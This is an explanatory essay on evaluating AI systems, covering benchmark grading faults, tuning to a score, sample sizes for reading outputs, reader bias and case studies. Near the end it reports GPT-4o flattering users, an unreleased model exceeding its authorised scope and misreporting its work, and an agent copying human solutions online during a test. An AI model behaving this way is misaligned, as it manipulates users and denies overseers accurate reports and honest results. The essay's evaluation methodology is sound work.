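A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps. Changing the scaffold accounted for 36 of the 53 points, and correcting the grading and tasks accounted for the other 17. Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in the standard scaffold, while the older Opus 4.1 did almost ten points worse, and the developers don't know why. They had assumed that putting all the models in one scaffold would make the comparison fair.

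The grading errors had several causes. When the developers built the benchmark, they ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, which is a range that should contain most further results. With three runs, the usual formula for such an interval is

accepted range = average ± about 5 × standard deviation

If all three runs produce the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the accepted range shrinks to a single value, so the grader rejects an answer that differs only by rounding, such as 96.12 when the expected value is 96.124991. Some tasks had instructions that people could reasonably interpret in more than one way. In other cases, the grader rejected a correct method that the developers hadn't anticipated. The developers removed one task, which depended on a dataset whose web address no longer worked.

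Reading outputs before fixing the test would have exposed only some of this. When the developers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, so there were few outputs where an agent solved a hard task by an unexpected route. The developers conclude that many grading errors surface only with capable agents, and that the last unsolved tasks have to be checked by hand. A team therefore needs to read outputs again when a much stronger model arrives, even if it read them carefully at the start.

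*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model would succeed about half the time. According to Anthropic, METR discovered that agents in several tasks were instructed to reach a stated score but had to exceed it to pass. The fault favoured models that ignored the target and kept going over those that stopped there as instructed, which is worse than lowering every model's score equally.

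Somebody could have found that mismatch without any model outputs, by comparing the instructions with the grading code or submitting a solution that landed exactly on the target. The same is true of a fault that an audit found in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in only one place.

| Fault | Did the designers fix the test too early? |
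|---|---|
| τ²-bench passes only a refusal | Largely. They allowed for one right response, and a strong model produced others |
| CORE-Bench rejects valid but unexpected methods | Yes, though the agents of the time could have revealed only some of them |
| CORE-Bench rejects rounded answers | No. This is an ordinary bug, and trying a rounded answer would have exposed it |
| CORE-Bench relies on a dead web link | No. The link stopped working |
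| CORE-Bench uses one scaffold for every model | Partly. The assumption suited earlier models better |
| METR's tasks and grader disagree about thresholds | No. This is an ordinary bug |
| Terminal-Bench expects an unstated file location | No. This is an ordinary bug |

Reading a few hundred outputs before finalising the test would not have prevented two other ordinary bugs, which had even less to do with grading outputs. In December 2025 the maintainers of the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, which covers the predecessor of τ²-bench, removed one agent's results because the agent's file of worked examples contained test questions. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, which limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

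So fixing a benchmark too early explains a minority of these well-known faults, and the jump from 42% to 95% came more from the scaffold than from the test. The collection is also biased, because people investigate when a strong model gets a surprisingly low score, and in the CORE-Bench case the investigator worked for the company that made the model. Mistakes that raise scores attract less attention. TAU-bench, for instance, used to count empty responses as successes. A team that reads only the failures will miss errors like this, so it should read some passes too.

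Bean and colleagues recommend an error analysis once a benchmark exists, to check whether models fail because they lack the intended ability or for an unrelated reason, such as trouble with the answer format. They didn't count how many of the 445 benchmarks include one, because their review questions didn't cover this. Their worked example is GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems whose creators published no error analysis. Other researchers later sorted the errors into types and used them to improve models.

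### Tuning to the score

Once a team has a score, people start trying to raise it. Suppose the email team had written its test from the product specification, before reading any summaries. The test checks that each summary has the right order number and stays under 40 words. At first, 12% of summaries fail at least one check. Another 8% pass both checks but have a fault the test doesn't cover, such as omitting a safety hazard. Suppose also that no summary has both kinds of fault.

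The team works on the order numbers and instructs the model to keep its summaries short. Fewer summaries now fail the checks, but the shorter summaries leave more out.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a tested fault | 12% | 4% |
| Summaries with only an untested fault | 8% | 14% |
| Benchmark score | 88% | 96% |
| Summaries with no fault (true quality) | 80% | 82% |

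The score depends only on the tested faults, so it rises by eight points. Untested faults rise by six points, which leaves a real gain of two:

change in true quality = fall in tested faults − rise in untested faults

A manager looking at the benchmark will see that failures have fallen by two-thirds, but the share of faulty summaries has fallen by only a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Support staff may even be worse off, because they can see when a summary is too long but not when it fails to mention a burning smell. If untested faults had risen by more than eight percentage points, a larger share of summaries would have been faulty despite the better benchmark score.

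These figures assume that the repair causes new faults. If the untested faults had stayed at 8%, true quality would have risen to 88%, and every point gained on the benchmark would have been a real improvement. The team can't use the score to distinguish these cases, so it has to read a random sample of summaries from before and after the change and look for any kind of fault.

The same thing can happen across a whole research field. Bean and colleagues describe how the techniques that survive increasingly suit a benchmark's tasks when many people use it, even if nobody cheats. GSM8K may have had a related problem. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which Bean and colleagues attribute to *contamination*, meaning that the original questions or close copies were probably in the training data.

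Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress anyway. The article's main example is ImageNet, an image classification test on which a neural network beat its rivals in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom. This fits the email example, where tuning to a poor test still produced a small improvement.

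Many others besides Hardt have criticised benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews about 100 publications that discuss the limitations of benchmarks. The reviewers chose the publications for that reason, so the number doesn't indicate how many benchmarks have serious faults.

### Changing the test later

A team that finds any of these faults can correct the test, but its new scores then measure something slightly different from its old ones. METR's time horizons are a good example because METR published both sets of results. In January 2026, it expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it also updated 53 (METR, 2026). Most of the removed and updated tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or ways for an agent to get a good score without doing the intended work.

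| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Time horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5's time horizon divided by GPT-4's | 16 | 59 |
| Time for horizons to double, from 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The ratios in the table are rough because the estimates behind them are uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes on the old test and from 117 to 480 on the new one. A week earlier, METR (2026) had published a warning from one of the method's main authors that many people overstate its precision. Even so, anyone who compared GPT-5's new result with GPT-4's old one would get a ratio of 25, which neither test gives on its own.

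METR could re-estimate only 14 of the 33 models. Some were no longer publicly available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the software that runs the tasks. METR's long-term trend therefore combines old estimates for models from before 2023 with new estimates for later ones. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems and showed that the software accounted for a fairly small part of the change.

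Product teams can borrow that method. If only the grader has changed, the team can apply the new grader to its saved outputs. If the inputs have changed, the team has to run the old version of the product on the new inputs, which may be impossible if it rents its model and the supplier has withdrawn it. Before retiring a test, the team should run both the old and new tests on the current version so that it has at least one point of comparison.

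Correcting only some models' scores can also mislead. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists Opus 4.5 at 95.5% after manual validation and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.2% with no manual validation listed, both run in Claude Code. These scores are 33 points apart, but the gap is about 16 points when both models are graded automatically. We don't know how large the gap would be if people had also regraded Sonnet's answers.

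hamel.dev is relaxed about losing comparability. A test set should present new challenges as the product evolves, it argues, and teams can follow long-term progress with product measures such as the number of active users or the share of customers who leave. Those measures don't depend on the test set, but they also respond to prices, seasons and competitors, so they can't establish whether last month's prompt was better than this month's. A team that needs that answer has an incentive to keep using a test it knows to be faulty.

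### The case for writing tests first

Anthropic's own guide describes many of these faults but still advises teams to start early, with 20 to 50 simple tasks. At the start of a project, teams can turn product requirements into test cases fairly easily. If they wait too long, they end up "reverse-engineering success criteria from a live system".

Suppose a tool that summarises emails has been running for a year without tests. Engineers have changed the prompt thirty times, and nobody remembers why the prompt forbids the word "soon". Support staff have learned to open the original email whenever a summary mentions a refund. Anyone who writes a test now will find it hard to tell which behaviour somebody intended, which is an accident, and which is a fault that staff have learned to work around.

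Tests written late are also vulnerable to anchoring, because people who have watched a tool for a year may have got used to its faults. A test written before launch records what the team wanted when it had no results to excuse. The hiring experiments also support committing to criteria early, since doing so removed the discrimination. Anthropic doesn't make this argument, but it may be the best reason for writing something down early.

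Anthropic's small number of tasks is reasonable too, because early changes tend to have large effects. A rise from 40% to 80% on 30 tasks is very unlikely to be chance. A mature product might improve only from 80% to 85%, and detecting that reliably would take roughly 900 separate tasks per version, or fewer if both versions are tested on the same tasks. A small test is therefore useful early on, when the team most needs quick answers.

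Anthropic recommends *eval-driven development*, in which a team writes tests for something the agent can't do yet and then works until it passes. Anthropic often builds features that it expects models to handle well enough in a few months. Scores on the tests start low, and when a new model comes out, the team can rerun them to see which features now work. According to Anthropic, teams without tests need weeks to assess a new model, while competitors with tests can upgrade in days. Reading outputs can't easily replace the tests, because people would have to read a new set for every model.

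Husain and Shankar generally oppose fixing a benchmark early. They argue that a team can get stuck trying to decide what to evaluate, or put work into metrics that don't affect quality. They recommend that a team spend half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs whenever it makes a significant change, and write tests for "errors you discover, not errors you imagine". In hamel.dev's notes on the text-message service for carers, Husain says that if a generic score rose from 3.72 to 4.2 overnight, nobody would know whether the service had improved.

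### Where the two sides agree

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Anthropic wants the first 20 to 50 tasks to come from "real failures", so someone must already have run the product and noticed what went wrong. It tells teams to start with the checks they already do by hand, then look through bug reports and support requests. It also does not take a score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some transcripts. Husain and Shankar want teams to turn confirmed failures into a set of examples to rerun after every change, and say that such sets often grow to 100 or more.

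METR's routine illustrates how much human work an established benchmark can still need. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model, which should take a day. In practice it takes at least one or two weeks, partly because the software breaks or tasks need fixing, and partly because several people review the runs flagged for possible cheating.

People disagree mainly about tests for abilities that no version of the product has yet shown. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. But a team that practises eval-driven development expects low scores at first, so it may struggle to tell a hard task from a broken one.

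Anthropic's remedy is a reference solution, a known good output that passes every grader, which proves that the task is possible and that the graders accept at least one good answer. It would have exposed Terminal-Bench's problem with file locations if the solution's writer had worked only from the instructions and saved the file somewhere other than where the grader expected it. A reference solution doesn't show whether the graders accept other good answers, and CORE-Bench's graders rejected some. A test written before agents have the ability it measures therefore needs another check when they first come close to passing it.

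Neither side compares teams that wrote tests first with similar teams that read outputs first. One of Anthropic's examples slightly weakens its warning about delay. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, started on tests after the agent was in wide use and built a working evaluation system in three months. Anthropic doesn't report how much harder the late start made the work.

### When an early test is right

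An early test makes the most sense when the requirement comes from outside the model's outputs. Anthropic outlines a test for a refund agent that must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The company using the agent knows these rules before the first request, and a program can check them. Husain and Shankar accept early tests for this kind of constraint.

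A known rule can still produce a bad test if it describes a method instead of the result that matters. The airline policy prohibited modifying a ticket but not cancelling it and rebooking. For the refund agent, a check that no single payment exceeds $100 would pass three payments of $90 for the same order. Checking the total for each order would catch them.

Safety limits also justify early tests, because a team shouldn't have to wait for harm to occur. If the email tool omits a fire hazard from one summary in 1,000, a developer who reads 100 random summaries has about a 90% chance of seeing no such omission. The team should therefore write test emails about hazards before launch. It should also include harmless messages with similar words, such as a complaint that the kitchen gets hot in summer, or the tool may end up marking everything as urgent. Passing these tests would show only that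 the tool handles hazards the team thought of.

Regression tests are less controversial, because people write them after seeing a failure. Anthropic expects such tests to pass nearly 100% of the time, so a drop is a sign that something has broken. Anthropic also moves tests of new abilities into this group once the agent passes them reliably.

Early tests are hardest to justify for qualities such as a helpful tone or a useful level of detail. No policy document defines these, and readers often change their minds after reading twenty outputs. The team can still draft a definition, but it shouldn't yet give managers a score they will want to compare with next quarter's.

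## How many outputs must be read, and what does reading get wrong?

Reading twenty outputs can change someone's mind about what a good summary looks like, but twenty is a small sample for finding out what a product gets wrong. The number to read depends mainly on how rare a fault the team wants to find.

### The chance of seeing a fault

Suppose a fault affects a share p of all outputs, and a reader draws n of them at random. Any one output is free of the fault with probability 1 − p. If the outputs are independent, all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

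chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the fault occurs | 30 outputs | 100 outputs | 300 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 79% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 10% | 26% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a reader needs roughly 3/p outputs, where p is the fraction of outputs with the fault. A fault in one output in 20 takes 60 outputs, one in 100 takes 300, and one in 1,000 takes 3,000. The 100 transcripts that Husain and Shankar suggest are enough for faults that affect at least about 3% of outputs.

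If a reader finds no faults in n outputs, the real fault rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the fault rate at which a sample of n outputs would contain no faults only 5% of the time. For example, after a reader finds no faults in 60 summaries, the real fault rate could still be as high as about 5%.

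Both calculations assume that the reader notices every fault. Someone who notices only half of them needs 600 outputs, rather than 300, to find a 1% fault. One sighting may not be enough either, since readers can easily dismiss a single odd summary as a fluke. In 100 outputs, the chance of seeing a 1% fault at least twice is only 26%, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 470 outputs.

### When to stop reading

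Nobody knows p in advance, so readers tend to stop at saturation, for instance after 20 outputs in a row without a new failure type.

Stopping after 20 outputs in a row show no new type of failure is a weaker rule than it looks, because the developer checks it after every output. Suppose there are so many rare failure types that each output always has a 10% chance of showing a new one. A block of 20 outputs chosen beforehand would show nothing new only 12% of the time. But a developer who checks after every output will find 20 in a row with nothing new within the first 100 outputs more than three-quarters of the time, and will stop even though the next output still has a 10% chance of showing a new failure type.

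A better guide is the number of failure types that the reader has seen exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War:

chance that the next fault is of a new type ≈ number of types seen once / number of faults noted

If a reader has noted 40 faults and six of them are the only ones of their type, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next fault will be of a new type is 6/40, or 15%. This is the chance that a fault picked at random from the 40 has a type not found among the other 39, and the next fault should behave much like the one picked.

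*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the estimate in a proof and gives a bound on its error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 40 faults, the error is large. A simple calculation gives a plausible range of about 7% to 29%, which is somewhat too narrow.

The 15% is the chance that the next fault, not the next output, will be of a new type. If the 40 faults came from 100 summaries, with no more than one per summary, about 6% of new summaries should show a new type.

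The estimate also depends on how finely the reader groups the notes. The rarest failure type on the invented email team's list had three cases, so the estimate would be zero. But only one of the 14 serious omissions involved a fire risk. If the developer had made safety hazards a separate type, that type would have had one case, and the estimate would be 1 in 40. Teams should therefore do this calculation before merging their notes into broad groups.

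Software testers have a similar problem. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares them to ecologists who trap insects in a rain forest and estimate how many species they have missed from the rare ones they catch. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a tool that feeds generated inputs to a program, on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs. But a fuzzer can run far more inputs than anyone could read, and even a year without finding a vulnerability doesn't prove that there is none.

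In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give an upper limit on the chance that the next output shows a type of failure not yet seen. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, even after every output. They explain the method with an imaginary gambler who bets that this chance is below, say, 10%. The gambler loses money when a new type appears and wins a little when none does. While the chance is still above 10%, the odds are against the gambler, so large winnings are good evidence that it has fallen below 10%. New types appear quickly at first, which could ruin a gambler who bets from the beginning, so the method spreads the money over bets that start at different times.

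They tried this on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. An LLM judge identified the failures, and software sorted them into 538 types. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing an unseen type. This target is modest because only about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure. A version that used an imperfect automatic labeller needed only 896 reliable labels, but 8,943 sessions.

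The grouping was very fine, with 538 types for at most 1,033 failed sessions. A team with ten broad types would reach the target much sooner, but it would know less about what could still go wrong. These calculations hold only if the product and its users stay the same, so a team that rewrites its prompt has to start counting again.

### Samples that break the arithmetic

A *convenience sample* is whatever is easiest to get, such as the developer's own test prompts or the newest emails in the inbox. With such a sample, the calculations above apply only to outputs of that kind.

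Suppose the email tool's summaries omit the customer's main request for 20% of emails over 400 words, and such emails make up 5% of the mail. The fault then affects 1% of all summaries. A developer who reads 300 emails short enough to fit on the screen won't see it. By the rule of three, the developer can conclude that fewer than 1% of short emails have this fault. Reading 3,000 more short emails wouldn't reveal anything about the long ones.

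The remedy is to draw a random sample from everything the product handled over a typical period. The team can still oversample long emails if it weights the results by each group's share of the mail. If long emails make up 5% of the mail, and 20 of 100 long emails have the fault but none of 100 short ones do, the overall rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0% = 1%. Li and colleagues make the same kind of adjustment when testers' tasks differ from users', but it works only if the team knows how the two differ, which nobody does when colleagues try out a product over lunch.

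Similar outputs also carry less information than the same number of varied ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a small model's score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates.

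A standard formula for surveys gives a rough idea of the loss:

equivalent number of independent outputs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

m is the number of outputs from each source, and ρ measures how similar outputs from the same source are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the email team reads ten emails from each of ten customers and ρ is 0.3, its 100 summaries give about as much information as 27 independent ones. Qiu found a much smaller loss of information with coding tasks, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much as 26 chosen at random.

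The loss can be worse for rare faults. If a fault affects every email from one customer in 100 and no others, reading ten emails from each of ten customers gives a 10% chance of seeing it, while reading one email from each of 100 customers gives a 63% chance.

### Choosing between two prompts

Finding a fault takes one sighting by an attentive reader, but choosing between two prompts means estimating a difference, which takes more outputs than most people expect. Suppose a developer reads 20 summaries from each prompt and passes 18 from prompt A and 15 from prompt B, or 90% and 75%. For two independent samples of size n with pass rates a and b, the usual 95% margin on the difference is

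margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n)

The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two prompts is 1.96 × √(0.0045 + 0.0094), or about 23 percentage points. Prompt A is ahead by 15 points, so the data are compatible with anything from an 8-point lead for B to a 38-point lead for A.

That margin is probably too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and checked how often the usual intervals contained the true value. The formula for these intervals relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Even with 100 questions and a single model, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a prompt passes 20 out of 20, the formula wrongly gives its pass rate a margin of zero.

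Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small comparisons. Their method also gives the probability that one prompt is better, which is closer to what the developer wants to know. If every pass rate was equally plausible before the reading, 18 passes against 15 gives prompt A about an 88% chance of being better. The remaining one-in-eight chance of picking the worse prompt may be acceptable if the team can change it back the next day.

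Running both prompts on the same 20 emails usually helps, because both then face the same difficult emails. In the best case for A, it passes every email that B passes, and the two differ on just three emails, all in A's favour. Even that doesn't show that A is better, because with two equally good prompts, three differences would all favour the same prompt a quarter of the time. If the true pass rates are 90% and 75%, the team needs about 100 separate emails per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

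### Conclusions from a single failure

People often change a prompt after reading far fewer than 20 outputs. For *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed people without AI expertise trying to design prompts. They worked opportunistically rather than systematically and tended to generalise from single failures. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the study is a poor guide to what prompts can do now, but it is still just as easy to generalise from a single failure.

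*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) warns against judging a model's ability from a single output. A model of that period might fail at a task and then succeed when someone reworded the request, so one failure didn't show that it lacked the ability. One success was also weak evidence that a model could do the task in general, especially if someone had picked the example for a demonstration.

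Chance variation can make a useless prompt change look like a fix. Suppose the email tool leaves a refund request out of its summary on 30% of its runs on one email. The developer notices the omission, adds a line to the prompt and runs the email again. Even if the new line does nothing, the second summary will include the request 70% of the time, and the developer will probably believe that the line worked. The chance of getting only good summaries by luck doesn't fall below 5% until the ninth run. The developer should also test the new line on other emails, since it may improve the summary of one customer's email but make another's worse.

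### Twenty people without reference labels

*Prompting in the Dark* studied 20 people who revised prompts without reference labels. Using a spreadsheet tool, each person wrote a prompt asking GPT-4o to sort tweets about COVID-19 into five categories, from extremely negative to extremely positive, according to that person's own judgement. They read the labels and revised the prompt at least four times, in sessions of about an hour and a half to two hours. They lost accuracy about as often as they gained it.

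Half the participants received 10 tweets per round and half received 50. Some also saw the model's explanations for its labels. Afterwards, everyone labelled 50 other tweets by hand, and the researchers measured how often the labels from each version of a person's prompt matched that person's own.

| Group | Accuracy of first prompt | Accuracy after four revisions | People whose accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|
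| Everyone | 54.2% | 55.3% | 9 of 20 |
| 10 tweets per round | 56.4% | 57.0% | 3 of 10 |
| 50 tweets per round | 52.0% | 53.6% | 6 of 10 |
| Saw the model's explanations | 59.0% | 56.3% | 2 of 8 |
| Did not see explanations | 51.0% | 54.7% | 7 of 12 |

Participants nevertheless rated the tool 6.4 out of 7 for helping them improve their prompts. Most had probably noticed real faults and made sensible-looking changes, but they had no way to see what else those changes did. The group with 10 tweets per round was more satisfied than the group with 50, though the difference could easily be chance.

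The study doesn't show that revision makes prompts worse. The final set had only 50 tweets, so a couple of labels could decide whether someone's accuracy rose or fell, and nine rises against ten falls is roughly what useless revisions would produce. The comparisons between groups are even less reliable. By chance, the people who saw explanations started eight points ahead, and a good prompt is easier to make worse. Nearly all the participants were students, and few had used a language model to label data before.

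The researchers recommend labelling 50 to 100 items by hand before writing the prompt. The tool could then hide those items and show only the accuracy score, so people still feel free to change their minds about the task. They also suggest occasionally asking people to relabel some items. They haven't tested this design, but it would at least have shown half the participants that their prompt was getting worse.

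### Tired readers and hopeful ones

*Prompting in the Dark* describes reviewing tens or hundreds of items as exhausting, but the study did not measure fatigue and could not track how carefully people read. Fatigue could distort a comparison between prompts. Suppose two prompts both produce faults in 20% of summaries, and a developer reads all of prompt A's summaries before lunch and all of prompt B's after. If the developer catches 90% of the faults in the morning and 60% in the afternoon, A will appear to have an 18% fault rate and B a 12% one.

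Shuffling the two sets together removes most of that bias, though the reader will still miss some faults. Shorter sessions should reduce these misses. The developer can also add ten of the morning's summaries to the end of the day's reading. If the reader then misses faults that were obvious in the morning, the later verdicts should be rechecked.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret unclear evidence as support. A developer who has spent all morning on a new prompt wants it to beat the old one. Suppose 20 of every 100 summaries from each prompt are borderline. If the developer passes 14 of the borderline summaries from the new prompt and six from the old one, the new prompt's pass rate gains eight percentage points without its summaries being any better.

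Hiding the name of the prompt or model until the reader has recorded every verdict helps keep the reader from favouring one. A colleague can do this in a spreadsheet in a few minutes by shuffling the rows and keeping the key. The reader may still recognise a model because it writes longer summaries or uses more bullet points. To check for this, the reader can guess the source of each output at the end. If most guesses are right, the reader may have known which prompt they were favouring, and someone with no stake in the result should repeat the reading.

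Hiding prompt names doesn't stop a reader from favouring an explanation. A developer who is convinced that the tool leaves out whatever customers mention late in an email will see every omission as an example. Before reading further, the developer should write down what would count against the idea, such as omissions of details from an email's first sentence, and search for those too.

### When two readers disagree

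A second reader can catch what the first one missed and show how much the verdicts depend on who is reading. For example, two people on the email team could separately judge the same 100 summaries.

| | Second reader passes | Second reader fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First reader passes** | 70 | 10 |
| **First reader fails** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, which sounds good. But each reader passes 80% of the summaries, so even if they had handed out their verdicts at random, they would both pass 64% and both fail 4%, and would agree 68% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two readers get beyond that level:

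κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. In the table, both readers failed only ten of the 30 summaries that at least one of them failed. Kappa can be low even when readers agree on almost everything, because when faults are very rare, most of the agreement could be chance. A team should therefore keep the table's four counts as well as kappa.

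Agreement can be low even when no one has made a mistake. *Prompting in the Dark* asked participants for personal judgements, and average kappa was 0.25 between participants and 0.11 between participants and the dataset's official labels. It also counted any mismatch as a full disagreement, even one between "negative" and "extremely negative", and one participant said they tended to avoid the extreme labels. This gives some support to Husain and Shankar's preference for pass or fail.

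High agreement can be misleading too. The participants who saw the model's explanations had an average kappa of 0.33, against 0.19 for the others, but their prompts didn't become more accurate. They may have just followed the explanations. Two colleagues who read together could also influence each other, so a second reader should finish before seeing anyone else's verdicts, including an LLM judge's.

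The readers can then go through their disagreements. If one of them overlooked a sentence, they correct the verdict. If they understood the criterion differently, they reword it and regrade the affected summaries. If they want different things from a summary, somebody has to choose, and the team should record that there was a choice.

Two independent readers can also estimate how many failure types they have both missed, using a method ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose the first reader finds ten types and the second finds eight, with five types on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's types, so the second reader's eight are probably about half of all the types, and the total is roughly 16. Together they have found 13, so about three are still missing. The real number is probably higher, because the method assumes that every type is equally easy to find,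 but some are harder for any reader to notice.

### Choices that nobody recorded

A developer who spends an afternoon reading outputs makes dozens of small decisions, such as which emails to use, whether to rerun a strange output, which prompts to abandon, and when to stop. Each decision can be reasonable, but if the developer records only the final comparison, nobody else can tell how many chances there were for a lucky result.

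Suppose a developer tries five prompts, each with a true pass rate of 80%, and reads 20 outputs from each. There is about a 68% chance that at least one prompt will pass 18 or more. If the developer then reports that this prompt scores 90%, the count is accurate but overstates the true pass rate. Psychologists had the same problem when researchers tried one analysis after another and published the one that reached statistical significance.

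A short log solves part of the problem. It should record how the developer chose the outputs, how many they read, every prompt they tried, and which outputs they left out and why. The developer should also decide before starting how many outputs to read, or use a method such as Li's that allows for repeated checking. Even with a complete log, the winning prompt's 90% isn't a fair estimate, so the developer still has to test that prompt on emails that weren't used to choose it.

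## What do reading and scoring each find when both are used?

The most direct way to compare reading with scoring is to look at cases where people did both with the same system. Several of these cases come from companies explaining what went wrong with their own products, so they overrepresent failures and include only what the companies chose to disclose. In some, the readers were staff or customers who noticed something while using a product, rather than people working through a sample of transcripts.

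### A model that tested well but "felt" slightly off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that turned out to be more sycophantic than the previous one. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's checks had found before the release.

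| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Scored tests on fixed datasets, including tests of behaviour | Generally looked good |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on trials by expert staff, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks" | Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
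| A release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI released the model because it had good scores, despite a vague unease about it. Two days later, it was clear that the model's behavior was a problem. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The testers deserve some credit for noticing a change, but they didn't diagnose the problem. They described the change as a matter of tone, which gave OpenAI no estimate of how often it happened or how much harm it could do. Someone could have asked them to save the replies that felt wrong and then looked for what those replies had in common.

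It is also hard to know how much weight the testers' unease deserved, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. For example, if one update in ten is bad, and testers complain about 80% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones, an update they complain about has only an 18% chance of being bad. If they complain about just 5% of the good ones, the chance is 64%.

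The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because they partly measured user approval, which the model had been partly trained to win. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which can favour agreeable replies. The A/B tests also counted thumbs up and thumbs down.

A scored test for sycophancy might well have caught the problem. Staff could have thought of one without reading the new model's outputs, because they had been discussing the risk for a while and OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged the behaviour. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. The case therefore supports testing known requirements early at least as strongly as it supports trusting readers. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let qualitative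 concerns block a release even when the A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would handle without human help. But Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done. Someone who reads only final outputs could easily miss both faults, because a false report of a task can look just like a true one. This doesn't show that testers missed them, but it is a good reason to test for them deliberately.

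### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares reading and scoring over a set of tasks, rather than for a single release as in the GPT-4o case. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task and had written automatic tests for their solutions. The agent never saw these tests. Over repeated attempts, its code passed all of them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

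METR's staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and asked whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests, but the reviewers judged none ready to use.

| Fault found in review | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests supplied with the code | 91% | 100% |
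| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except for the first fault, attempts that passed had roughly the same problems as attempts that failed. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. Its version passed a thorough set of 26 tests and worked like the human version. But the agent didn't use a function the project already had for part of the job, added unnecessary checks, and didn't provide adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix this attempt, and an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four that passed. That average is about a third of the time the developers originally took per task.

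Manual review also made the test score more trustworthy. Both projects are public, and METR's reviewers found that the agent had looked up the human solution online in several runs. METR excluded those runs, which the tests would have counted as successes.

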